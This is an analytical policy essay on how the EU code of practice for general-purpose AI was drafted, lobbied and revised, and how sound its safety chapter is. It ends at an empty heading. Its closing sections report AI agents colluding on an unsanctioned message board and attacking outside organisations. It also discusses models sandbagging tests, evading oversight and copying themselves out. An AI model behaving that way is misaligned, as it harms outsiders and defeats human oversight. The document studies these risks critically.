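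Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment because of his industry ties. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that he chaired the Siemens board and sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and Temasek, an investment company with holdings across the digital industry. He had suspended his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, but the groups thought these could still influence him.

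The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September. By then the groups had waited three months without a reply from the Commission, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). One of the campaigners, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, said that Snabe owned millions of euros in AI company shares. The title of the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) indicates that the inquiry concerns whether the Commission followed its staff rules and its rules on special advisers, not whether Snabe has given biased advice.

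Snabe did not write the code and has no formal role in enforcing it. An envoy for industrial AI needs to understand factories, and people who do have often worked for companies like Siemens. A board seat is still a much closer tie than past employment, because a board member has a current duty to the company.

The appointment matters for the code because it reflects the Commission's standards. The Commission set conflict-of-interest rules for the code's chairs and its own scientific panel, then gave an advisory post on AI to the serving chair of a company with a large stake in the technology. It chose to set the rules for the code's chairs, and nothing obliges it to apply them to whoever leads the revision.

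### Ways to protect a chair

A fixed term is the most familiar protection, but it is weak on its own. Watson had one, and governments elected someone else when it ended. Members of the vaccine committee normally served four years, but Kennedy ended all their terms in a day. Limiting chairs to one term would at least remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment.

On a standing committee, staggered terms also help. If 17 members serve four years each and about four leave every year, a new minister needs a little over two years to appoint a majority. This only works if the minister can't dismiss the remaining members without good cause. Good cause would include a hidden conflict of interest, misconduct or persistent absence, but not disagreement with the authority.

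Allowing removal only for cause protects bad chairs as well as good ones. It would have kept in place the vaccine advisers Kennedy dismissed in 2025, but it would also have kept Cox in charge of the clean-air committee after the 2020 election until his term ran out. People who support the rule because of the first case should be prepared to accept it in the second. This drawback is smaller for a code, because the chair would need protection only from appointment until the authority approves the text. The Commission should not decide alone whether it has good cause. A small panel that includes member states could decide instead, but it would have to do so within weeks, because a court might well rule after the code was finished.

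An authority could still bypass the chair, as American officials did with their new vaccine committee. The US Clean Air Act provides a partial remedy by requiring the environmental agency to explain itself if it proposes a limit that differs in an important way from its committee's advice. The AI Office could accept a similar duty whenever its guidance departs from the drafters' stated understanding of a clause. The drafters would then need to write a short explanation of each disputed clause before their mandate ends.

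The most useful protection is probably a right to publish disagreement with the authority. It takes few resources and doesn't depend on a court. When the environmental agency disbanded its particle panel, the specialists could still meet and publish their own range, and anyone could compare it with the official advice. The European chairs' closing statement served a similar purpose, but it covered what should happen after publication and didn't discuss what had happened to the text.

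The chairs could publish their final text on the day they hand it to the Commission, a few weeks before the official version. The Commission could still ask for changes, but anyone could see what changed by comparing the two versions. Providers would also see the stricter wording and might refuse to sign until the Commission softened it, though they already had that opportunity with the late draft they received in June 2025.

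An authority that dislikes public criticism may choose more obedient chairs next time. Publishing the list of candidates and the reasons for each choice would make this harder to hide, but the authority could still find a well-qualified expert who agrees with it, as both American administrations did when they chose a chair for the clean-air committee.

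## How the European code changed over four drafts

The chairs published three drafts before the final text, so outsiders can see which clauses changed even when they don't know who asked for the changes. All thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the opening statements of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). In the second and third drafts, the safety chairs added short notes explaining what they had changed and why. The last round of changes was made when the process was least open, and it is also the hardest to explain because the final text has no such notes.

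### Seven safety clauses compared

In this table, "clearer" means that a change made a duty easier to interpret without making it much more or less demanding. The "Final text" column describes the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| Clause | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every provider must treat as systemic | Six: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Five: automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Four: discrimination leaves the list | The same four | Clearer, then weaker |
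| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list | On the list, as a risk "from model propensities" | Covered only if "reasonably foreseen" and specific to high-impact capabilities | Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights, then decide which are systemic | Weaker, then slightly stricter |
| Performance indicators | Promised for later | More than 60, many with targets such as "80%" | None: "vulnerable to specification gaming" | None | Stricter, then weaker |
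| External evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the provider can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similarly safe or the search for evaluators fails | Weaker, then stricter |
| Whistleblower protection | "appropriate whistleblowing protections" | Detailed duties, such as acknowledging a report "within seven days" | "not retaliating against any worker" who reports systemic risks to the authorities | No separate commitment; non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture | Clearer, then weaker |
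| Reporting before release | Reports go to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to" | Due by release; two weeks earlier is "encouraged" | A report for each model on the market | Due by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Weaker |
| Exemption for similar models | Less testing for "very similar models" | Less testing if most safety researchers would expect "a very similar risk profile" | Only for models "derived directly" from a safe one | For models similarly safe to a reference model, whether derived from it or not | Stricter, then weaker |

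The first draft looks strict partly because it was vague, so the code did not simply get weaker with each draft. The chairs called the first draft "light in detail", and a company could have decided for itself how much testing was "sufficient".

Some duties also became stricter. In the first two drafts, companies had to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the final chapter sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In the third draft, the chairs added AI models to the insider threats that companies must guard against, in case a model copies itself out of the company's systems. They also dropped a rule that companies must repeat their risk assessment every six months, then partly restored it in the final text for each company's most capable models.

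### Why discrimination left the compulsory list

Critics most often cite the removal of large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list of systemic risks, a change Google and Microsoft had requested in identical wording. Some commentators call this a deletion, and others call it a move to an optional list. The final text requires providers to consider several types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. But a provider can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model, which it cannot do for cyberattacks or loss of control.

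The AI Act provides a legal argument for the change. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a small, outdated model that sorts job applications can reject women just as unfairly as the newest one. In the second draft, the chairs had described discrimination as a risk from a model's propensities, or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. The AI Office had added a note to the same draft warning that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, because the definition had to apply equally to companies that did not sign the code.

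But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights and harm that results from a model's reach. A bias in one popular model can spread to every product built on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar point about the code in general in its response to the third draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared large models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every car that contains them.

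The chairs also kept large-scale manipulation on the list by tying the risk to advanced capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy, although older models can write propaganda too. They could have tried something similar for discrimination, for instance by limiting the clause to models capable enough for companies to trust them with hiring or lending decisions.

The AI Act therefore allowed the change but did not require it. Lobbying may have determined which of two defensible readings of the law prevailed. The choice matters more now than in 2025 because the EU has since postponed the AI Act's rules for AI systems used in hiring.

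### Changes the chairs made because providers objected

The chairs' notes are the best public evidence that companies changed the code. In the second draft, the chairs named providers' concerns as a reason for several changes.

One change was to the timing of reports. Providers feared that sending the AI Office a safety report before release would imply that they needed its approval, so the chairs made the report due at release. The providers had a point, since the AI Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. But receiving a report early does not give the AI Office a veto, and the chairs could have said so in the code. They did this for another clause in the same draft, which required companies to disclose whether outsiders influenced their release decisions, by stating that it did not require outside authorisation.

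This change looks more like a concession than a correction. Under the final text, the AI Office may receive a full report three weeks after the public starts using a model, if the office believes the company is acting in good faith. The interim report helps, but the office has much less time to spot a problem before release than under the first draft.

Publication is a better example of a legal limit. Under the first draft, companies would publish their safety frameworks and reports, with some redactions. They objected that this was burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to publish their risk assessments. In the second draft, the chairs accepted shorter documents of the kind that companies already published with new models. The third draft required publication only "where necessary" to assess or reduce systemic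 risks.

The chairs also dropped a rule that the report for the AI Office had to be the same one the company used for its own decisions. They attributed this change to "some respondents" rather than to providers. The respondents had called the rule onerous, and the chairs worried that legal departments might start demanding strict approval before staff could even research a risk. This concern is realistic because company lawyers often discourage employees from writing down things a regulator could later read. But the rule was also the simplest protection against a company giving its board one account of a model and the AI Office another. The chairs instead required the report to include the reasoning behind the release decision, which a company can write after it has decided.

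These notes show influence, but they don't show that it was improper. The chairs asked for objections, received some and explained how they responded. By the third draft, the notes were less useful for tracing influence because the chairs mostly credited "stakeholder feedback" without naming providers.

### Why the numerical targets disappeared

In the second draft, the chairs proposed more than 60 key performance indicators. One would have required most large companies to aim to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. At a company with 500 researchers, that is roughly 50 people's time.

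In the third draft, the chairs removed all the indicators, in several cases because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without achieving its purpose. For example, the second draft's target was for 80% of a company's tests for its most serious risks to be state of the art. A company with six state-of-the-art tests out of ten could drop three of the outdated ones and reach 86% (six of seven) without running any better tests.

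This is a good reason to drop percentage targets, but it applies less to indicators that set deadlines. One gave outside evaluators access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, and another had companies publish their reports within five days of release. Deadlines are hard to meet in a misleading way, so the chairs could have kept them and dropped the percentages.

Simplification probably explains the rest. In the third draft's opening statement, the chairs wrote that they had focused mainly on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the code and adding essential details. They reduced the number of commitments from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final text, largely by merging them. A shorter code can be just as strict, but without indicators the AI Office has fewer simple ways to show that a company has done too little.

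### External testing and the "loop-hole"

The second draft required external evaluation only if a provider lacked the expertise to assess its model itself or couldn't show that the model posed no more risk than those already on the market. The chairs explained that providers had called outside testing unnecessary and onerous, and said there were too few evaluators. Other participants had insisted that outside testing be mandatory, and the chairs tried to satisfy both sides.

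The third draft reversed the default by requiring companies to obtain an outside assessment unless they could justify an exemption. A company that did nothing would therefore break the rule, whereas under the second draft somebody would first have had to establish that the rule applied. The final text kept this approach even though several industry representatives had called mandatory outside assessment unfeasible, which is evidence that the chairs did not give companies everything they wanted.

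How much testing the code requires depends on its exemption for similar models. Some exemption makes sense, since a company that releases a slightly smaller version of a tested model learns little by repeating every test. In the second draft, the chairs relied on what "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect, which nobody could easily check. In the third, they warned that a broad definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

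They therefore limited the exemption to models made directly from a safe one, for instance by compressing it or training it further. The new model also had to score no higher than the original on tests of general ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The exemption did not apply if the company had made changes likely to increase the model's abilities or weaken its safeguards.

The final text still bases the exemption on the two models' test scores and known differences, but the new model no longer has to be derived from the reference model. A company can therefore train a model from scratch and claim the exemption if it seems no more dangerous than its reference model. This may be a technical correction, because what a model can do matters more than how the company built it. It also widens the loophole that the chairs had warned about four months earlier. Without a note explaining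 the change, outsiders can't tell whether the feedback convinced the chairs or they gave in to pressure from companies.

### What whistleblowers lost

The second draft's long clause on whistleblowers mostly repeated duties that companies with more than 50 employees already had under an EU directive. The chairs had added the details because participants asked them to restate the most important duties. Removing the details took little away from workers, so simplification is a good explanation for most of this change.

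The third draft's shorter clause did add to existing law by protecting workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not the company had broken the law. The directive protects people who report breaches, but a model can be dangerous before anyone has broken a rule. The directive also did not cover breaches of the AI Act until August 2026.

The final text lists non-retaliation as only one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. A company that punished a whistleblower would struggle to claim it had such a culture, but it could point to other examples on the list, such as staff surveys. The clause is weaker than a direct promise, and the change shortened the text by only a few lines.

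### Why a match does not prove cause

Campaigners often compare a company's demand with a later change in the text. This is a reasonable way to find clauses worth investigating, but it cannot show that the demand caused the change. If a clause has an obvious flaw, both companies and academics will object to it, and the chairs may notice it on their own.

The identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. This is evidence of how they lobbied, but it does not show how the chairs responded. Chairs who noticed the repetition might even have given the papers less weight, treating them as one argument submitted twice.

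Lobbying also overlaps with the other explanations. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to provisions it calls "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". It also argues that some of them require people and tools that are still in short supply. The chairs gave the same reasons for many of their changes: simplification, legal limits and technical feasibility. A chair who removes a clause because it exceeds the law may be acting on a lobbyist's argument, and that argument may be correct.

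A fairer test would compare the companies' success rate on different kinds of request. Suppose companies ask for 40 changes, of which academics or civil society groups also want 25:

| | Changes requested | Adopted if the chairs follow arguments that others share | Adopted if the chairs defer to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and others | 25 | 17 | 10 |
| Companies only | 15 | 3 | 10 |
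| Total | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A campaigner would find 20 matches in both cases. The difference appears only in the separate rows for shared and company-only requests. But a high success rate for company-only requests could mean that the companies knew something others didn't, so somebody would still have to check whether the requests were sound. Outsiders could try this comparison if the AI Office released the hundreds of survey responses on the first two drafts.

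The best evidence that companies influenced a particular clause would be dated versions of the text from before and after a meeting with them, along with the minutes. It would also help to find an odd phrase or a mistake from a company's paper in the next draft, since that would probably not be a coincidence.

Unchanged clauses are also hard to interpret. In the second draft, the chairs warned that they might not have considered some of the feedback yet, so a company whose request was not adopted in December may still have been waiting for a decision.

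### The copyright chapter as a comparison

The copyright chapter went through the same process under different chairs, the law professors Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard. The immediate commercial stakes were probably larger than for safety testing, because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of copyrighted text, images and music. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The companies also had well-organised opponents, since publishers, record labels and film producers have their own lobbyists.

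The "Third draft" column of the next table describes *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025).

| Clause | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reproduce protected works | Companies are "encouraged to avoid an overfitting" | "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" | Proportionate technical safeguards to prevent infringing output |
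| Copyright owners' opt-outs, beyond the basic web standard | "best efforts" | "best efforts" | "best efforts" | A direct duty, but only for recognised or widely used methods |
| Pirate websites | "reasonable measures" to exclude them | The same for "widely known websites" | "reasonable efforts", for sites that European courts or authorities have identified | A direct duty to exclude such sites |
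| Data collected by others | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | Seek assurances from the supplier; sometimes check "random samples" | Try to find out whether the collector respected basic opt-outs | No measure |
| Summary of the company's copyright policy | No such duty | Publish it | "encouraged" to publish it | Encouraged to publish it |

The change from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts" affected the clause on overfitting, which here means a model learning parts of its training material so closely that it can reproduce them. Lawyers usually consider "best efforts" more demanding, although some courts see little difference. The chairs kept "best efforts" for opt-outs in all three drafts, so critics are wrong to describe the change as general.

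Other changes to the overfitting clause probably mattered more. The second draft covered output that was identical or recognisably similar to a protected work. Peukert and Castets-Renard weakened this in the third draft, which covered memorisation only "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". A company could have argued that a model that reproduced a song once did not count. The same sentence also replaced "overfitting" with "memorisation", which was technically a better term because a model can memorise particular passages even if it works well on new material.

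The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the copyright section as containing the second draft's core measures "in a simplified and clearer form". That is accurate for some clauses, but not for this clause or for the requirement that companies publish a summary, which the third draft dropped.

The final text reversed much of the earlier weakening. It requires safeguards that prevent infringing output rather than efforts to reduce a risk, and it dropped the word "repeatedly". The duties on opt-outs and pirate sites also became firmer, though each covers fewer cases than in the second draft. The final text also removed the clause on data collected by others. This may be the most important loss, because a company can avoid the rules on web crawling by obtaining a dataset from someone who ignored them.

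Both groups of chairs weakened several clauses in the third draft and strengthened some of them again in the final text. A cause common to both groups, such as the push for simplification or pressure from the same companies, explains this better than any one chair's personal leanings, but comparing the groups can't separate those two causes.

People apply a double standard to changes that match an industry's demands. Copyright owners protested against the third draft, and the final text moved partly in their direction. If such a match proved that technology companies captured the safety chapter, it would also prove that the music and publishing industries captured part of the copyright chapter.

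### Does the code ask for less energy data than the law?

In most of these disputes, companies complained that the code required more than the AI Act does. The European Ombudsman has an open inquiry into whether the code requires less than the Act on energy reporting.

The Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the consumption is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computing resources used. In the first draft, the chairs wanted companies to explain how they assessed energy consumption, and suggested including details such as the hardware's location, its energy sources and the estimated emissions. Only the authorities would have received this information.

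On the form in the final transparency chapter, companies report the energy used to train a model, but for everyday use, when the model answers people's questions, they report only the amount of computation. This is the most likely gap, and it could be large, because a popular model may eventually use more electricity answering questions than it did in training.

The chairs explained in the form that energy consumption during use depends on factors outside the model. If a company moves a model to chips that need half as much electricity for the same work, the model's energy use halves while the computation stays the same. The argument is convincing for models that anyone can download, since the developer doesn't know what hardware other people use. It is much weaker for a company that runs its model in its own data centres and pays the electricity bill. The Act lets providers rely on computing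 resources when energy consumption is unknown, but a company that runs its own model could measure its consumption or make a good estimate.

The Ombudsman cannot rewrite the form, but if she found fault, she could recommend that the Commission correct it. A finding would also matter to signatories, because following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. A company could complete the form and still be required to give the AI Office a figure that isn't on it.

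### How outsiders judged the result

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded in spring 2025 that providers' privileged access had helped them weaken the code. They were judging the third draft, so their conclusion doesn't cover the final text.

Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act took a similar view of the same draft, telling the Commission in March 2025 that it was dangerous and undemocratic to use a code to narrow a law that Parliament had agreed. They worried most that companies could treat risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. One of them, Brando Benifei, later judged that the final code had struck a balance. It required companies to consider these risks, although it did not return discrimination to the compulsory list.

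The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, complained in July that the final code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers. Torchio and Goodger, writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, thought the Commission had handled most of the drafting well, despite its secrecy in the last months.

The campaigners and the industry association judged the code against different baselines, so complaints from both sides don't show that the chairs found a fair middle. The campaigners mostly compared the code with earlier drafts, while the association compared it with the least that the AI Act might require. The final clause on reporting can disappoint both, because the AI Office gets its information later than it would have under the first draft, and companies are still expected to provide a detailed report that the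 Act does not explicitly mention.

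## The technical quality of the final European code

The chairs could have written a poor safety chapter even if no company had lobbied them, so its quality should be judged separately from who wanted which clause. This means asking whether two competent readers would understand each measure in the same way, whether companies can carry it out, whether research supports it, and whether the AI Office could find out if a company ignored it.

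The first outside reviews were fairly positive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) called the code the world's first major effort to turn high-level safety principles into enforceable measures. Both reviews appeared within weeks of the code's publication, before anyone could see how companies would use it.

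### One model's route through the chapter

Suppose a signatory trains a new model that can write software and work for hours without supervision. The table shows step by step how the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, would apply to this model.

| Step | What the chapter specifies | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Finish it at least two weeks before release, send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review it at least once a year | When to run lighter tests during training |
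| Identifying risks | Always cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic, and which scenarios to study |
| Evaluation | Use state-of-the-art tests, include open-ended testing, and work as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would | Which tests to run, and whether to express the risk as a number or a word such as "moderate" |
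| Acceptance | Define measurable tiers of ability, including one the model hasn't reached; add a safety margin; go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is and what counts as acceptable |
| Safeguards | Make them robust against deliberate attempts to get around them | Which safeguards to use |
| Security | Protect the model against thieves comparable to ten professionals with several months and €1 million | Which stronger attackers to plan for |
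| Outside evaluators | Have them test the model before release unless an exemption applies, and give evaluators free access afterwards | Whom to choose, and how many |
| Model report | Justify the decision to release; include test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test | How much detail is proportionate to the risk |
| Incident report | Send a first report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Whether an event is serious enough to report, at least at first |

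The chapter specifies much of the process but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with identical models could therefore follow every step and reach opposite decisions about release.

### How well the measures are specified

The security clause is among the most precise. It describes the attackers, so a company can test its defences by hiring ten professionals to try to steal the model. The clause exempts models whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. But the chairs didn't specify which capabilities to compare, so the exemption could be read to cover a model that is worse than its free competitors at most tasks but better at designing a pathogen.

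Other measures depend on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. That definition is nearly circular. The glossary also defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so if they all neglect a certain kind of test, none of them falls short of best practice. The chairs partly addressed this by often requiring the "state of the art", which they define as going beyond best practice, but the AI Office would then have to show that a better method exists.

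The exemption for models that are similarly safe to a reference model also has a gap. A company can use any suitable model that was on the market before the chapter came out as its reference, even if that model never went through the chapter's full assessment, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable. The gap matters less each year, because a new model qualifies only if it is about as capable as its reference or less so, and few leading companies want to release the equivalent of a model from mid-2025.

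The rules on testing fit the evidence well. A model's score depends heavily on the tools and time it gets, so the chairs require companies to give it at least as much of both as a realistic attacker would. Companies must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test. And they must tell the AI Office about changes that could make safeguards less effective, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. This last requirement was far-sighted, since according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

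The evidence for risk estimation is much weaker. Companies have to estimate the probability and severity of disasters that have never happened. The code lets them answer "moderate", which reflects the state of the science, but almost nothing that happens later could prove that answer wrong.

The sampling rule is easier to assess because it involves a number. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of test runs, the five random samples the rule requires have a 95% chance of missing it. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous run. It can request more than five, and companies must include any runs that materially inform their understanding of the risk. The clause is adequate if the office requests more samples and has enough people to read them. It is doubtful that the unit does, since Stan counted 36 people there in July 2026.

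### What was new for the companies

Leading developers had published voluntary safety policies before the code existed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had helped popularise such policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

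Both comparisons appeared in December 2025, but most of the policies predate the code and so show roughly what companies were willing to promise without it.

| Measure in the code | What the twelve policies contained | Source | Old or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of dangerous ability | Nine had capability thresholds | METR | Mostly existing practice |
| Protection against theft of the model | Eleven covered it | METR | Existing practice, with more detail |
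| No release while the risk is unacceptable | Nine had conditions for halting a release | METR | Mostly existing practice |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Seven included this | METR | Existing practice at several leading companies |
| Assessment of manipulation | Two listed it as a threat: Google DeepMind and NVIDIA | METR | New for most |
| Outside testing before release | Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on letting outsiders repeat tests, but kept it discretionary | Stelling and colleagues | New as a default duty |
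| Limits on suppressing outsiders' findings | None promised this | Stelling and colleagues | New |
| A risk executive with no responsibility for products | Eight scored zero for having a risk executive at all | Stelling and colleagues | New for most, though optional |

The chairs built the core of the chapter from methods the industry already used. This is good evidence that the core is feasible, but it means the code also relies on the industry's assumption that capability thresholds are the right way to decide when a model is too dangerous.

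The code's clearest advance is its protection of outside evaluators who study a model after its release. A company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, who might otherwise keep quiet about a serious flaw for fear of losing access or being sued. For tests before release, however, the company only has to give the AI Office any available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

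The code changed which risks companies must examine. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its policy in April 2025, three months before the code required companies to examine manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its policy that September. The code may have encouraged this, but Google DeepMind could have been planning it anyway. By contrast, Cohere and NVIDIA listed unlawful discrimination in their policies, although the code lets companies decide whether it is a systemic risk.

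The requirement for a separate risk executive is flexible. A company that follows the chapter's model structure, which includes such a person, can presume that it has allocated responsibilities properly, but it may choose another structure. Incident reporting is a firmer addition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, by July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandates for reporting incidents with general-purpose AI. The AI Act created the duty to report, and the chairs supplied the deadlines and the contents of a report.

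It is harder to tell whether companies became more careful after signing. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve policies a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices already in its competitors' policies would score 54%. Much of the shortfall, at least in what companies put in writing, therefore reflects choice rather than technical limits.

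These scores do not show that anyone broke the code. The researchers used criteria other than the code's, and they scored written promises, which can differ from what companies do. A signatory may also send the AI Office a much fuller framework than the one it publishes. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its practices align with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company's account of its own compliance helps outsiders see how it interprets a clause, but they would need the underlying reports to know whether it did the work well.

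Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their policies without clearly justifying it. The code should make this harder to hide, since companies must record what changed and why whenever they update a framework. But the full record goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Is training compute the right trigger?

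The chairs did not choose the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, and they criticised it in their July 2025 statement because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities.

A typical language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments in the training data). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 operations and brings it under the whole chapter, although 13% more data would hardly change what the model can do.

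Compute also misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a model may achieve far more with better tools or more time to work on a problem.

On the other hand, a company can estimate compute before training starts, and the estimate doesn't change if the model underperforms on a test. With a threshold based on capabilities, companies would have to test a model to find out whether they were required to test it. The chairs' suggestions included raising the compute threshold and giving companies a fast, reliable way to show that a model above it is not among the most advanced. Using compute as a first filter and capabilities as a second seems better than relying on either alone. The European Commission still describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. That description will become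 less accurate if the threshold stays where it is.

### Letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how much freedom the acceptance clause leaves. METR based this template for a fictional developer mainly on the code. One of its tiers for cyberattacks applies when a model can solve half of the problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the code does not prescribe these tiers and that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient for them.

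Another company could set the tier at 24 hours instead of METR's eight. A model that reliably solves problems that take experts 12 hours would then have passed METR's tier but not the company's. Both tiers are measurable, as the code requires. The company would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, but the office has no official number to compare it with.

Setting one threshold for all companies would have been difficult in 2025, because researchers did not know which test score corresponds to a given chance of disaster. A wrong number in the code could have falsely reassured companies, and the chairs had no quick way to correct it. Having companies set their own thresholds also let the AI Office compare several approaches before settling on one.

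That defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The AI Office now receives frameworks from all the leading signatories. It could publish an anonymised range of their thresholds and ask any company near the lenient end to explain its choice. This would create some of the pressure of a common standard, even though no one knows exactly what the threshold should be.

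### Reports that arrive with the model

The AI Office gets a company's framework before a model's release but may have to wait for the full report on the model. Until the report arrives, the office can know how the company plans to judge the model but not how the model did. This delay is less of a problem if the company can withdraw the model, but it is serious if the company releases the model for download, because nobody can recall the copies.

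Because the report is due when a company puts a model on the market, a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff may not have to send the AI Office a report. The chapter does require lighter tests during development and covers a model's "use", including by the company itself, but the office might never see the results unless it asked for them. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires companies' published frameworks to cover internal deployment, as Stelling and colleagues note. METR added a section on internal-use risk reports when it revised its template in November 2025.

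### Did the experts define the problem too narrowly?

Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, makes a different objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report for focusing on models and technical fixes and treating everything else as an add-on. Researchers in system safety treat accidents as failures of a whole system of software, people and organisations. For example, an aircraft engine can pass every test and still contribute to a crash if the airline skips maintenance and the pilots misread an alarm.

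Dobbe was writing about a different text, but several of the same experts worked on both it and the code. If the argument is right, removing every tie to industry would not have broadened the chairs' view, because experts with similar training can overlook the same things even when they have no financial reason to.

The chapter partly addresses this criticism. Companies must consider the software around a model and the people who oversee it, and one of the ten commitments covers responsibilities and risk culture within the company. The chairs also worked under a law that regulates models separately from the products built on them. Still, the four compulsory risks mostly concern what a model could do or help someone do. A hospital that relies on a mediocre model and dismisses the staff who used to catch its mistakes may cause serious harm without involving any of these risks.

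### Testing the chapter on the incidents of 2026

The attacks by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face and by Anthropic's Claude on three other organisations are a practical test of the chapter. In the Hugging Face case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

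The chairs had anticipated many of the factors involved. The chapter's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to evade human oversight, to know that it is being evaluated and to collude with other models. Signatories must assess the risks of both loss of control and cyberattacks, so they should have studied scenarios in which the two occur together.

The chapter is weaker on containment. It tells companies to put models in sandboxes (closed computing environments), but the stated aim is to stop a model from copying itself outside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do their damage without copying themselves anywhere. The general duty to use appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life would cover such an attack, but the next edition should state directly that a test environment must also protect outsiders from the model.

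*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether any of this applies during testing. The AI Act has an exemption for research, but under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, a model's life begins with its main training run, and companies should assess risks continuously from then on. The code also explicitly covers development before release. The exemption is harder to invoke for a model that is already on sale, even if the company is using it in a test.

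### What companies reported

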